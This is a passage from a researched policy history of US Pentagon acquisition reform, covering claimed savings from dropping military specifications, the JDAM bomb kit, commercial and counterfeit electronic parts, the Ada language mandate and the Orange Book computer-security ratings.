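Only the $7.2 billion would reduce spending that the Pentagon had already planned, and the programmes had used a significant portion of it to meet their own needs. Avoiding an unbudgeted expense can still save money that a programme would have had to find later, but the size of the saving depends entirely on a forecast of what the programme would otherwise have spent. The Navy, for instance, credited reform with $3 billion of avoided costs on its F/A-18E/F fighter, all of it from before fiscal year 1995, which began only three months after Perry signed his memorandum.

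The Air Force claimed the largest saving, $5.4 billion on the C-17 transport aircraft. This combined $2.7 billion from a review of what the remaining aircraft ought to cost, $1.7 billion from building them faster and $1 billion from signing a multi-year contract. The Air Force also credited reductions in specifications and standards, but none of the three amounts is specifically for them. Earlier that year, GAO had found that the estimated cost of the whole programme had fallen by only $174 million, from $43 billion. Higher costs for research, modifications, construction and field support had limited the reduction.

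The Army's Longbow Apache helicopter is a similar case. The Army reported that it had replaced 18 military specifications with performance specifications and reduced the number of military standards from 29 to 1. But it attributed the $1 billion saving to multi-year buying and larger annual orders, which would have saved money under the old milspecs too.

GAO then checked whether the programmes had become cheaper overall. It compared cost estimates from December 1993 and December 1995 for 33 of the 63 programmes, after adjusting for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons ordered. On average, costs had risen by 2 percent. Ten programmes had become cheaper and 23 more expensive, with changes ranging from a fall of 19 percent to a rise of 66 percent.

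The reform may still have saved money, because costs might have risen by more than 2 percent without it. Some programmes reinvested their savings, so the military may have received better equipment for the same money. GAO acknowledged that it could not separate such reinvestment from other changes in cost, and that the reforms were only a few years old. But the result was bad news for officials who hoped to spend the savings on other weapons. The Pentagon generally agreed with the report.

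GAO left claimed savings on operations and maintenance out of the $29 billion. Most programmes had reported no such savings. Of the $16 billion that was claimed, about $14 billion came from a single class of amphibious ship, and all of that $14 billion was expected after 2002. The totals therefore cover only the cost of developing and buying weapons, and readers cannot tell from them whether equipment bought under the new rules cost more to repair.

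### The guided bomb kit

The strongest evidence of savings comes from the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a guided bomb kit. Government analysts had estimated that such a kit would cost $68,000 in 1993 dollars under a traditional programme if the military bought 40,000. The Air Force could not afford enough kits at that price, so it set a ceiling of $40,000 in 1991 dollars, or about $42,000 in 1993 dollars. By 1998, the price was around $15,000 in 1993 dollars, according to Lorell and colleagues.

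The saving depends on the starting price. Over the planned purchase of about 89,000 kits, the fall from $68,000 to $15,000 saves about $4.7 billion, while the fall from the ceiling saves about $2.4 billion. Lorell and colleagues estimate that the saving was at least $2 billion. The Air Force claimed almost $3 billion in its report to the Pentagon, but GAO found that only $78 million of this came from an approved budget. Development costs changed much less. Budget figures show a fall of about 15 percent, while the Pentagon's own cost analysts projected a rise of about 10 percent.

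The kit was accurate despite its low price. The military had asked for one that would typically land within 13 metres of its target, and in the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo it reportedly achieved 6 metres.

Dropping milspecs certainly contributed to the savings, though the programme later brought back a handful, including two that let the bomb connect to and communicate with the aircraft carrying it. Without most of the old requirements, the contractor, McDonnell Douglas (later part of Boeing), could redesign even the shipping container. The milspec container was made of aluminium, held one kit and cost about $1,600. Its fibreglass replacement, based on commercial electronics packaging, held two kits and cost $600, which saved about $1,300 per kit.

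Commercial parts saved less than their reputation might suggest. One estimate put the savings from plastic-encapsulated electronic parts at $535 per kit, about 3 percent of the 1998 price. In their fuller analysis of JDAM and two similar munitions, Lorell and colleagues attribute the main benefits to how the Pentagon structured and managed the programmes, although the executive summary of *Cheaper, Faster, Better?* lists commercial parts among the main sources of savings.

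The most important feature was the price target. Most of what the Air Force wanted from JDAM was negotiable, but the price ceiling was one of seven fixed requirements, along with accuracy and compatibility with certain aircraft. Contractors could propose lower performance if it reduced the price. One used the government's own combat model to show that the kit would be much simpler and only slightly less effective if it did not have to withstand quite as much low-altitude flight before release. The Air Force agreed to the change.

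McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed Martin competed through the first phase of full development. Each contractor had a team of 10 to 12 government staff whose job was to help it win, and every six months officials gave each contractor a report card on its proposal. The final choice depended mainly on the production price each would commit to.

The contract then gave the winner reasons to hold to its promised prices. If it did, it would remain the only supplier for an agreed number of production lots, retain control of the design and keep any further savings it found. If it raised prices without a good explanation, it would have to open its books to the government and train a competitor at its own expense. Some of the contractors' representatives doubted that the government could enforce these terms in the later lots, where it planned to buy most of the kits. They thought a company's concern for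 its reputation would do more to restrain prices.

In 1996 officials from JDAM and a similar munitions programme estimated how much each reform had contributed to their expected production savings. They attributed 40 percent to treating cost as a fixed requirement, 20 percent to making the contractor responsible for the whole system's performance, and 20 percent to eliminating milspecs. These estimates were subjective, but Lorell and colleagues broadly agreed with them. If the 20 percent figure is right for JDAM, eliminating milspecs saved about $5,000 per kit, measured against the ceiling price.

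Any such split is somewhat artificial. A contractor can't do much to meet a demanding price target if the customer also dictates the parts and the method, which is why Lorell and colleagues describe eliminating milspecs as an enabler. But without a price target or a competition, a contractor freed from milspecs would have had much less reason to pass its savings on to the government.

JDAM was also an unusually favourable case. The military uses each kit once and does almost no maintenance on it, so the programme shows little about equipment that has to last for decades. The military planned to buy tens of thousands of kits, which lowers the price of each. Programmes had to be low-risk to qualify for the pilot scheme, although the contractors disputed that JDAM was low-risk.

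The emphasis on price caused at least one problem. Boeing used an inexpensive brake, derived from a commercial product, to hold the bomb's fins steady before release. In tests with the bomb carried at one wing position on the F/A-18 fighter, at high speed and low altitude, vibration overcame the brake and fin shafts broke. Boeing replaced the brake with a locking pin and strengthened other parts. These changes added 4 to 5 percent to the price, or at least $75 million over the whole purchase, which was only a small part of the savings. Lorell and colleagues blamed Boeing's calculation of the forces involved, and thought the company had put cutting costs ahead of designing for an unlikely worst case.

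### Prices without much competition

On JDAM, competition largely replaced the cost reporting and audits used to control prices on older programmes. The Pentagon could end up paying more where it relaxed its checks on suppliers that had no real competitor. According to *Pick-Pocketing The Taxpayer*, a report by POGO, a watchdog group critical of the reforms, the Pentagon's inspector general found that AM General had overcharged the Army by $480,000 on a $4.9 million contract for Hummer engines. The Army also paid another company $174,675 for vehicle parts that the inspector general valued at $71,205. The reformed rules treated this second contract as competitively bid, which exempted it from much of the usual oversight.

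A watchdog group naturally picks the worst cases, and these involve small sums and changes to pricing rules, not milspecs. But they show how a supplier could keep the savings from deregulation or raise its prices, and Coopers & Lybrand's method could not detect either. The Stimson Center's *Acquisition Reform, at a Crossroads* describes a similar risk in current proposals to reduce oversight, which it predicts will weaken competition and raise contract prices.

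### Cost growth across many programmes

Another way to look for an effect is to compare many programmes from different periods. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, compared cost growth under the successive sets of policies that the Pentagon has used to manage its major programmes. It measured the increase over the original estimate in programme acquisition unit cost, which is the total cost of developing and buying a weapon divided by the number bought. In the passage that Breaking Defense quotes, IDA found "no statistically significant improvement or worsening" associated with the changes in policy. Its evidence was mixed for the years 1994 to 2000, when the Secretary's office supervised programmes less actively.

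This result is weaker than it may sound. Cost growth varies enormously between programmes, as GAO's 33 examples showed, and only a limited number of major programmes begin in any six-year period, so a modest improvement or deterioration could easily go undetected. The policies IDA compared also covered far more than milspecs, and budgets changed over the same years. When money is short, programmes competing for it have more reason to submit low estimates, which makes later cost growth look worse.

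Cost growth also doesn't measure savings directly. Suppose the reform lowers the expected cost of a missile from $1 million to $800,000, and the missile then costs $880,000. The Pentagon has saved $120,000 per missile, even though the cost grew 10 percent over the estimate. IDA's finding therefore suggests that the reform didn't make the Pentagon much better at keeping to its estimates, but it doesn't show whether the reform made weapons cheaper. *Lessons from a Long History of Acquisition Reform* (Baldwin and Cook, 2015) also calls the Pentagon's record mixed and notes that many systems have cost more than expected.

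The defence think tank CSBA compared acquisition reform with the Pentagon's other attempts to become more efficient. It estimated that closing and realigning bases had cut costs by at least $5.6 billion a year, partly because the forces had shrunk. It thought that acquisition reform and better business practices had also saved money, but by amounts that were "difficult to quantify". Total savings appeared to fall well short of the tens of billions that some earlier studies had suggested. Years after milspec reform ended, Drezner's *Measuring the statutory and regulatory constraints on DoD acquisition* was still proposing a research design for measuring the burden of the Pentagon's rules.

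## Commercial electronic parts in weapons

The Pentagon had less choice about buying commercial products in electronics than in any other field, because most chip makers no longer needed its business. A buyer can impose strict standards only while suppliers would rather meet them than lose the order. The Pentagon had that power over chip makers in the early 1960s but had lost most of it long before 1994.

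### How the Pentagon lost its influence over chip makers

In the early 1950s the armed forces badly needed better electronics. A 1952 study found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of vacuum tube problems. Later in the decade the military paid about twice as much for each semiconductor device as private customers did, and in return makers accepted its unusual requirements. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the chip industry, describes military demand for parts that worked across a wide range of temperatures as a major reason for the move from germanium to silicon.

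The government was also the first large customer for integrated circuits, which combine many components on one chip. IBM, the largest private customer of every major chip maker, decided not to use them in its new computers. NASA announced in 1962 that it would use them in the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. Filling these orders gave chip makers the experience they needed to cut costs. Civilian companies then began buying chips in far larger numbers, and the government's share of sales fell.

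| Year | Government share of all semiconductor shipments | Government share of integrated circuit shipments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 48% | – |
| 1962 | 39% | 100% |
| 1965 | 28% | 72% |
| 1968 | 25% | 37% |
| 1973 | 6% | – |
| 1977 | 12% | – |

According to Slomovic, the government roughly doubled its yearly spending on semiconductors between 1960 and 1977, from $258 million to $536 million before adjusting for inflation. The whole market grew from $542 million to almost $4.6 billion, so the government lost influence even as it spent more. Slomovic's government figures include NASA and a few other civilian agencies. For integrated circuits alone, Lorell and colleagues put the military share at over 15 percent in 1975, under 2 percent in 1995 and below 1 percent in 1997. Military sales still came to about $1 billion in 1997.

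Slomovic lists several reasons why commercial companies also became less willing to take military orders. The military's chips had to withstand more heat, cold and radiation, and its rules for assuring reliability were strict and highly specific. It expected a company to keep supplying the same chip for the life of a weapon, usually much longer than that of a commercial product, and the size of its orders was hard to predict. A company that made half its sales to the military could organise a factory around these demands, but one that made only 1 or 2 percent could probably earn more by having the same engineers work on commercial chips.

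Some companies separated their commercial and military work. McNally describes two Motorola plants in Phoenix, a world-class one for commercial work and an obsolete one for defence. Others let their military lines run down. AIL Systems, which was developing a family of radars, found that makers kept few military microwave parts in stock and waited for enough orders to justify a production run. Delivery often took six to nine months, and suppliers often discontinued parts with little notice. Lorell and colleagues blame the shrinking supplier base partly on defence cuts and the new preference for commercial parts, but mostly on the growth of the commercial market. Perry's reform therefore sped up a withdrawal that was already well under way.

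In 1979 the Pentagon launched a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, and by 1988 its cost had risen from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused to take part, and some other commercial makers did not bid because they disliked the specialised designs and possible security restrictions. The contractors produced working chips, but by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving circuit cards that used them. The contractors blamed programme managers who did not want to risk untried technology. Several companies outside the programme developed similar chips with their own money.

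### What a military-grade part guaranteed

Lorell and colleagues compare the three main grades of part on sale in the 1990s.

| | Military | Industrial or automotive | Consumer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature range | −55°C to +125°C | −40°C or −25°C to +85°C | 0°C to +70°C |
| Package | Ceramic or metal | Plastic or sealed | Plastic |
| Screening | Yes | Usually none, but available | Usually none |

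A sealed ceramic or metal package keeps moisture away from the chip, while plastic slowly lets some through. Makers screened military parts by testing every one, whereas commercial buyers more often approved a supplier or a manufacturing process and then relied on it. The military also required makers to keep records tracing each part to its production batch, so that if one failed, engineers could find the others from the same batch.

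Military specifications also controlled changes to a part's design. The maker of a commercial part could alter the chip or move production to another factory without telling its customers. A weapon that had passed its tests with the old version might then behave differently with the new one, even though the part number was the same.

The military and commercial grades overlapped. Many parts of both grades came off the same production line and differed only in the extra testing given to the military ones. Some commercial customers were also more demanding than the military. For example, suppliers of engine-control chips for heavy construction equipment might screen them for harsher conditions than those in a typical milspec.

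### Price and reliability

The extra testing for military parts could cost far more than the parts themselves. AIL compared military and consumer-grade versions of a radio component called a mixer. Both had a basic price of $410 for ten, but the supplier wanted another $15,000 to screen the military ones. In another case, the maker had stopped producing the military versions of two digital chips. Ten specially packaged and tested replacements would have cost about $20,000, so AIL bought nearly identical consumer chips for $10 to $20 each and spent $2,000 on its own temperature tests.

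The price difference in these examples is larger than usual because AIL was spreading fixed charges over only ten parts. It found an industrial-grade version of one custom radar part about 40 percent cheaper than the military version, and a consumer-grade power supply about 20 percent cheaper. Some industry experts argued that military parts could even be cheaper overall, because a contractor would have to pay to screen commercial ones before using them in a weapon.

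An Air Force experiment tested the idea on a larger scale. The contractor TRW prepared to use its automotive electronics plant in Illinois to build two of the 38 electronic modules that handle communications, navigation and identification on the F-22 fighter and the Comanche helicopter. Engineers replaced about 90 percent of the parts with commercial ones. They expected the modules to cost about 60 percent of the original estimate, with the few remaining military parts making up half of that cost. GAO attributed about a quarter of the savings, or roughly a tenth of the original estimate, to dropping milspecs that required special testing and screening, and a larger share to automated production.

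In early tests the modules matched or exceeded the performance, reliability and durability of the military versions and weighed about 15 percent less than the target. AIL had similar results with radar modules that mixed all three grades of part. They passed vibration tests and worked at temperatures well above the recommended limits, but their performance degraded seriously at temperatures below −30°C. These parts might suit a desert radar, but an Arctic radar would need heating or different parts.

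In a 1996 survey by the Electronic Industries Association, a trade body, seven of eight large military electronics contractors said they had used commercial parts in military equipment. The association concluded that contractors could use them without significantly degrading performance, though it called the supporting data limited. The contractors' greatest difficulty was finding out how a commercial part would behave outside its advertised range. They also had a commercial interest in the association's conclusion, since cheaper parts could help them win contracts.

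For some equipment, commercial technology was clearly more reliable. The most advanced electronic warfare systems on Air Force fighters still used travelling wave tubes, which were large, expensive and prone to failure. Commercial designers were moving to solid-state modules, which Lorell and colleagues describe as cheaper, lighter and much more reliable.

The evidence on plastic packages was less complete. TRW's engineers thought plastic-packaged chips suited most military uses, but a critic pointed out that there was little data on how they would fare in a missile stored for years, especially in humid places. TRW's tests showed that new modules could survive heat and repeated use, but moisture damage may take years to appear. The tests therefore supported using commercial parts in ordinary conditions, without showing that they would last as long as military ones in every weapon. By early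 2001 the Defense Standardization Program was announcing guidelines for using plastic-packaged chips in military and other rugged equipment.

### The wrong part for the conditions

Lorell and colleagues thought contractors could safely mix the grades if they chose each part carefully and tested the result. In practice, many programmes took less care. A Defense Science Board task force investigated why so many new weapons were failing their operational tests. Its report, *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), found commercial parts in every defence system, from small components to whole subsystems.

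The task force reported that programmes too often used commercial products that did not suit the application, which led to more failures than expected. Many of these products could not withstand the full range of heat, vibration and other stresses in military use. Programmes had chosen them to save money, often without planning for the work needed to make them reliable. Fitting a commercial subsystem into a weapon frequently took as much design and testing as a new subsystem would have. Some programmes had suffered delays or cancellation because the commercial product could not do what the military required.

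The Defense Science Board wanted engineers to check every component against the full range of expected conditions, and either choose a part that could withstand them or protect the part from the environment. It also wanted programmes to budget for modification and testing, and to allow no unproven devices into a weapon without a detailed risk assessment. It did not recommend going back to military parts everywhere.

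The section on commercial products in the task force's report gives no failure rates and names no programmes, so it is hard to tell how common the problem was. The task force also reported similar trouble with government-supplied equipment when a programme moved it from a gentler setting to a harsher one. That suggests the mistake was assuming a part would work in conditions where nobody had tested it. Milspecs had guarded against this by requiring a wide safety margin in every part, including the many that didn't need it.

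### Weapons that outlive their parts

Even commercial chips that worked well could become obsolete too quickly for weapons. By the mid-1990s a complex commercial part typically stayed on the market for two to five years, compared with five to twelve years in the 1980s. A major weapon could take ten years to develop and then serve for thirty or more. By the time it entered service, the chip its designers had chosen might be three or four generations old, and the newest version might not fit.

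Scores of the F-22's parts had gone out of production by the time a development aircraft first flew in September 1997. Engineers had identified hundreds that were already unavailable or would be within five years. Many were ordinary commercial parts. The aircraft's electronics might therefore need several redesigns during and after production.

Military parts were disappearing too. In a study for the Navy, AIL examined about 1,000 parts in the ALQ-99, a radar-jamming system dating from the 1960s. It found that at least 175 were no longer made and that at least 15 major manufacturers no longer existed. The true number of discontinued parts was higher, because AIL left out those the Navy had stockpiled. Keeping the old milspecs would not have solved this, since manufacturers could still have gone out of business.

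According to Lorell and colleagues, some observers saw three ways to respond. The Pentagon could stockpile enough parts for the weapon's whole life, although it would have to guess how many it needed. It could pay specialist firms high prices to keep making small batches of old parts. Or it could give the contractor a long-term, fixed-price maintenance contract and let the contractor update the design as parts changed.

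Many observers preferred the maintenance contract because the contractor would profit from finding cheaper and better parts. In 1995 one company offered to modernise a fighter's electronics on these terms for about a third of the Air Force's estimate of the lifetime cost. It planned to replace all the important electronic parts three times in ten years. Air Force reviewers found the bid largely credible, but the service shelved it because installing the modules would be expensive and other programmes needed the money. The offer also depended on forecasts of how quickly chips would get cheaper, and the Air Force would have had to give up much of its control over the design, a large concession for a buyer worried about unannounced changes.

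### Counterfeit parts

When a part goes out of production, whoever maintains the weapon may have to buy it from an independent dealer. That dealer may have bought it from another dealer, and nobody may know where the part originally came from, which gave counterfeiters a market.

*The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012) describes how counterfeiters worked. Scrap electronics arrived in Chinese cities such as Shantou, where workers removed the chips by hand and sometimes washed them in rivers. They sanded off the old markings, recoated the surface and printed new markings, which might show a later date or a wider temperature range. The committee counted these used parts as counterfeits, along with outright fakes.

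The committee announced its investigation in March 2011. Its staff asked several large defence contractors and some of their testing companies to report suspected counterfeits from 2009 and 2010. The companies reported about 1,800 cases involving a total of one million parts. The staff then traced about 100 cases back through the supply chain. More than 70 percent led to China, and almost all the rest led to known resale points in Canada and Britain for Chinese parts. The Chinese authorities refused to let the staff visit the mainland.

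The count included only fakes that someone had noticed, at only some of the Pentagon's suppliers, so the real total was probably higher. But these were suspected counterfeits, and the committee did not report how many parts the same companies had bought. The inquiry showed that the problem was widespread, but its findings were not enough to calculate what share of military parts were fake.

In individual cases, buyers knew little about the parts they bought. Suspect transistors in a night-vision and targeting system for the Navy's SH-60B helicopter came from a dealer in Shenzhen. They passed through five companies in Britain and the United States before reaching Raytheon, and at one point a broadcasting company sold them to a recycler as electronic scrap. In November 2010, an L-3 Communications division that made cockpit displays noticed that the failure rate of one memory chip had risen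 from 8.5 to 27 percent. By then it had installed chips from the suspect batch in more than 500 displays. The Air Force did not learn that its C-27J transport aircraft were affected until September 2011.

Contractors sometimes argued that a fake which passed their tests would work as well as a genuine part. The chip maker Xilinx disagreed, telling the committee that a used chip might work at first but that predicting how long it would last could be almost impossible. Xilinx had an interest in discouraging the resale of its chips, but its point is plausible, since testing whether a chip works today reveals little about how worn it is.

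Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, said at the November 2011 hearing that counterfeiters, not contractors, had created the risk. He also criticised China for failing to stop them. The Senate Armed Services Committee was harder on American buyers in its *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). It blamed the defence industry's reliance on unvetted independent distributors, as Stars and Stripes reported in *Flood of Chinese counterfeit parts put US aircraft at risk report says* (2012). The committee also objected that contractors could charge the government for replacing fakes they had failed to detect, according to Defense Daily. In one case the government paid nearly $2.7 million to repair missile-defence computers. Few companies warned others about counterfeits. Reuters (2012) reported that the government's shared database had received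 only 271 reports for the two years in which the committee found 1,800 cases.

In his opening statement, Levin said that the military often needed spares for systems 10 or 20 years old, and that it might have little choice but to buy them on the open market once the original maker had stopped production. He did not blame the policy of buying commercial parts. That policy probably made the problem worse, because commercial parts go out of production sooner, but the ALQ-99 study suggests that the military would have been looking for scarce spares even without it.

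A military rating did not protect buyers from counterfeits either. For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators set up a fictitious company and bought 16 military-grade parts online. None was legitimate, and some sellers supplied parts under numbers the investigators had invented. The sample was too small and selective to represent the market. Still, military parts sell for more, so counterfeiters have a good reason to put military markings on cheap chips. Buyers can rely on the marking only if they also have records that trace the part to its original maker.

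Congress responded with a law on where contractors could buy parts, which IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012) describes as favouring original makers and authorised dealers. From 2013 the Pentagon required its own agencies to report suspected counterfeits, and from 2014 it required its contractors to do the same. However, GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* later found that the Pentagon had not made clear how it would judge contractors' systems for detecting fakes.

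Shortages continued to create opportunities for counterfeiters. In Defense News' *Fake parts a Pentagon supply chain problem hiding in plain sight* (2022), the head of the Pentagon's in-house chip supplier said the incentive to sell fakes was greater than ever, at a time when buyers could wait two years for parts. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had more than 200,000 suppliers, and that the main federal procurement database had little information about where they made their goods.

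## Software and computer security standards that lost to commercial products

The Pentagon lost influence over software makers much as it had over chip makers, because commercial sales grew far faster than military ones. In the 1990s it gave up two demanding software standards. One required programmers to write military software in a language called Ada. The other, known as the Orange Book, graded the security of computer systems. Officials had hoped both would also shape the commercial market, but many of the military's own buyers did not follow them.

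### One language for military software

*Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council study requested by the Pentagon, reports a widely cited estimate that military software in the 1970s used 450 or more programming languages and dialects. Some were unique to one project, and often only the company that had written a system could maintain it. The Pentagon found no existing language that suited embedded systems, the computers inside weapons and other machines, so it sponsored a new one, Ada, and released it in 1980. It required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983 and extended the rule to most other military software in 1987.

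Ada's designers wanted the language to catch mistakes early. A programmer can define altitude and speed as different types of number, for example, and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) will reject code that adds one to the other. Ada also blocks a running program from reading past the end of a list, a common error that C, its main rival, does not check for.

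Perry's 1994 memorandum confused Ada's users, because contracts usually cited the language by its milspec number. That August two senior officials explained that buyers could cite Ada's civilian standard numbers instead. Their order, which Bassman (1994) posted to an online discussion group, required the services to buy commercial off-the-shelf software whenever it met their needs and to write everything else in Ada. A contractor who preferred another language had to show that it would lower the life-cycle cost. The Ada requirement therefore survived milspec reform, but it applied to less software as more commercial products became available.

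### Whether Ada reduced errors

The National Research Council collected what data it could find on finished projects. Four comparisons reported defects per thousand lines of code.

| Type of software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | – | – |
| NASA flight calculations | 2.1 | – | – | 4.8 |
| Embedded weapon systems | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | – |
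| Military information systems | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | – |

The comparison of compilers and tools was the most careful. It covered a project with more than a million lines in each language. Ada needed about 16 percent more lines per feature, but even with an adjustment for this, features written in C cost 1.37 times as much and had 5.9 times as many defects. The programmers were unusually experienced, so other teams might see a smaller difference.

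NASA's Ada projects cost 40 percent less than its Fortran projects for equivalent functions, according to one analysis. But an earlier analysis had found that Fortran teams achieved similar savings once they copied the Ada teams' way of reusing code. Military information systems cost more in Ada, at $30 a line compared with $25 in C or C++. Telecommunications software also cost less in C++ than in Ada, and had slightly fewer defects.

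The council concluded that Ada was more reliable, but that the evidence on cost was weaker. Two of the firms represented on its committee sold Ada products, and the committee acknowledged that only successful projects may have reported their data. The evidence that Ada reduces defects is still fairly good, because it comes from several kinds of software and the effect has a plausible explanation. But the NASA and compiler studies both found that other factors, such as design and testing, mattered more than the language.

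### Why the Ada mandate ended

Much of Ada's early trouble came from its compilers. Good ones took several years to appear after 1980, and the first were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were easier to write and sold more copies, so new processors usually got a C compiler first and often got an Ada compiler last. Many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in other languages. When Ada compilers improved, these organisations had little reason to reconsider.

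The Pentagon funded Ada tools mainly for its own contractors, which, along with export controls, made Ada harder for others to obtain. By 1996 only 6 of the 53 leading American graduate programmes in computer science taught it. A free compiler had removed much of the price problem by then, but programmers were building more of their systems around commercial databases, operating systems and network software. Vendors first published the code needed to connect these products to C programs, and Ada versions often followed months or years later.

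The waiver process worked badly too. The services granted only 31 waivers between 1992 and 1996, although they approved most requests. Yet C, which was never on the Pentagon's approved list, accounted for 22 percent of mission-critical code in general-purpose languages of Ada's generation in 1994. Some of that code may have been exempt, but the council concluded that many projects had ignored the process. According to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996), neither Emmett Paige, the responsible assistant secretary, nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on them.

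Other managers feared that asking for a waiver would make them look bad, so they used Ada even where it was a poor choice. The rule therefore constrained cautious managers most, whatever kind of software they were buying. Stricter enforcement would have produced more waiver requests, and the council doubted that the officials who granted waivers had the expertise to judge them all.

The National Research Council recommended keeping the Ada mandate for warfighting software, such as weapon control, and dropping it for everything else. The services had more than 50 million lines of Ada in weapon systems. The council also thought the Pentagon should either spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and support or drop the requirement altogether. At the time, the responsible agency planned to cut its support from $10 million a year to almost nothing.

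In April 1997 Paige ended the Ada mandate for warfighting software as well. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) told the services to choose a language for its effect on life-cycle cost, risk and interoperability. Ada was still a candidate, but they no longer needed a waiver to choose another language. The Aerospace Industries Association had wanted the mandate to end, even though it credited Ada with reducing its members' error rates. An executive at Rational, a leading seller of Ada compilers, told Keller that the change might even help the language, since many engineers resented having to use it.

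### The Orange Book's security levels

The Orange Book grew out of a problem with shared computers. In the 1960s, computers began to serve several users at once, and the military needed to stop a user with a secret clearance from reading top-secret files on the same machine. In 1972, an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of such protection was costing the service $100 million a year (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997).

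At first the military paid research contractors to build secure systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) describes how Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, led a change of strategy in the late 1970s. The government would publish criteria, commercial makers would build ordinary products to meet them, and government evaluators would grade the products. The Pentagon published the criteria in 1983 in a book with an orange cover. Products that met none of the levels in this table got the lowest grade, D.

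| Level | Main requirement |
| --- | --- |
| C1 | Separate users and let them control access to their files |
| C2 | Hold each user individually accountable and record security-related actions |
| B1 | Label data by classification and enforce the labels, even against a file owner's wishes |
| B2 | Apply those controls throughout the system and limit hidden ways of passing information |
| B3 | Concentrate the protection in a core small enough to analyse thoroughly |
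| A1 | Prove mathematically that the design fits a formal model of security |

The hidden channels at B2 could be subtle. Suppose a program that can read secrets also has access to an unclassified file. The computer locks the file while the program reads it, and a second program with no clearance can tell whether the file is locked. The first program can then pass a secret to the second, one bit at a time, by reading the file or leaving it alone.

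Each level included the requirements of those below it. Some of those involved wanted developers to select the requirements that suited each product's intended use. Marvin Schaefer, then chief scientist at the Pentagon's computer security centre, recalls that Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, won the argument for a single ranking (Schaefer, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*). Schell argued that procurement officers knew how to specify purchases but could not be expected to compare competing security designs. The centre evaluated products free of charge, and its staff expected developers to start at C2 and work their way up.

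### What an evaluation demanded

For an A1 rating, a company had to write its system's design in formal notation and use approved software to show that the design was consistent with the security model. It did not have to prove that the finished code matched the design. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who specialised in automated proof, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, replied that proofs about code were worthless if the design was wrong, and that by the time anyone could prove a whole system correct, its maker would be three or four versions ahead.

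Even proving the design was difficult. MacKenzie and Pottinger write that engineers on Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, had to do parts of the analysis by hand because the approved tools were slow and could not process complex specifications. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a Pentagon network, began in 1984, and it received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

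The lower levels also took more work than makers had expected. The criteria required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on it because they could not understand the products without it. According to Lipner, makers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were useless to the programmers. Contractors had responded to MIL-Q-9858A in much the same way.

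### Why the most secure systems did not sell

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) conceived a security kernel for its VAX machines in 1981. A security kernel is a small core of software that checks every attempt to access data. DEC had a prototype running by 1984 and began full trials with customers in late 1989. The developers were confident that it could earn an A1 rating, but DEC cancelled it in 1990 without putting it on sale.

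By then the VAX model it ran on was slower and more expensive than newer ones. To save time, DEC had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and customers were moving from shared machines to individual workstations. DEC had plans to fix these problems, but Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that sales would never repay the cost, though some of those involved thought there were enough potential buyers.

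Lipner later wrote the history of the Orange Book, so his emphasis on weak demand calls for some caution. But other companies had similar results. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even. For the planned successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, so the company chose B3. IBM built a B2 system and gave it to a security company instead of continuing to market it.

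Export rules reduced the market further, since a maker that reached the highest levels, B3 and A1, could lose foreign customers. The State Department restricted exports of operating systems at those levels because an adversary's secure computers would be harder for American intelligence to break into. DEC expected the restrictions to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies.

Military buyers also reduced demand for secure systems. They issued requests for proposals that seemed to require strong security, then waived or weakened the requirement when they saw that less secure products were cheaper and more modern. Each waiver left fewer sales over which to spread the cost of development and evaluation, so secure systems stayed expensive and the next buyer had more reason to ask for a waiver.

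Even with faster evaluations and no export controls, the top levels would probably not have found a large market, because few customers wanted what they offered. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to data than about secrecy, and commercial companies had no clearances to enforce. The military had trouble with these controls too. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, an email system based on the usual security model was almost unusable.

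The government had more success with less demanding security requirements. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required C2 for systems that handled national security information. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level, so government buyers could hardly avoid complying. Lipner counts 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some for successive versions of the same product. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only 15 were at B2 or above.

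A C2 rating could mean little in practice. In 1996 the rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers with no network connection and disabled floppy drives. Lipner also thinks makers might have added the C2 features without the Orange Book.

### What the Common Criteria changed

Canada and several European countries wrote their own versions of the Orange Book, and American makers often had to pass a second evaluation to sell in Europe. In the late 1990s, the countries agreed on a shared replacement, the Common Criteria. By 2014, 17 countries evaluated products under it and another nine accepted the results.

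Under the Orange Book, a simple device with few security features could not earn a high rating, however carefully its makers had verified it. The Common Criteria separated a product's features from the level of checking, and let buyers and makers combine the two as they liked. An early backer of the Orange Book, commenting on an American draft that took the same approach, predicted that people would pick whatever they wanted and "get hurt real bad".

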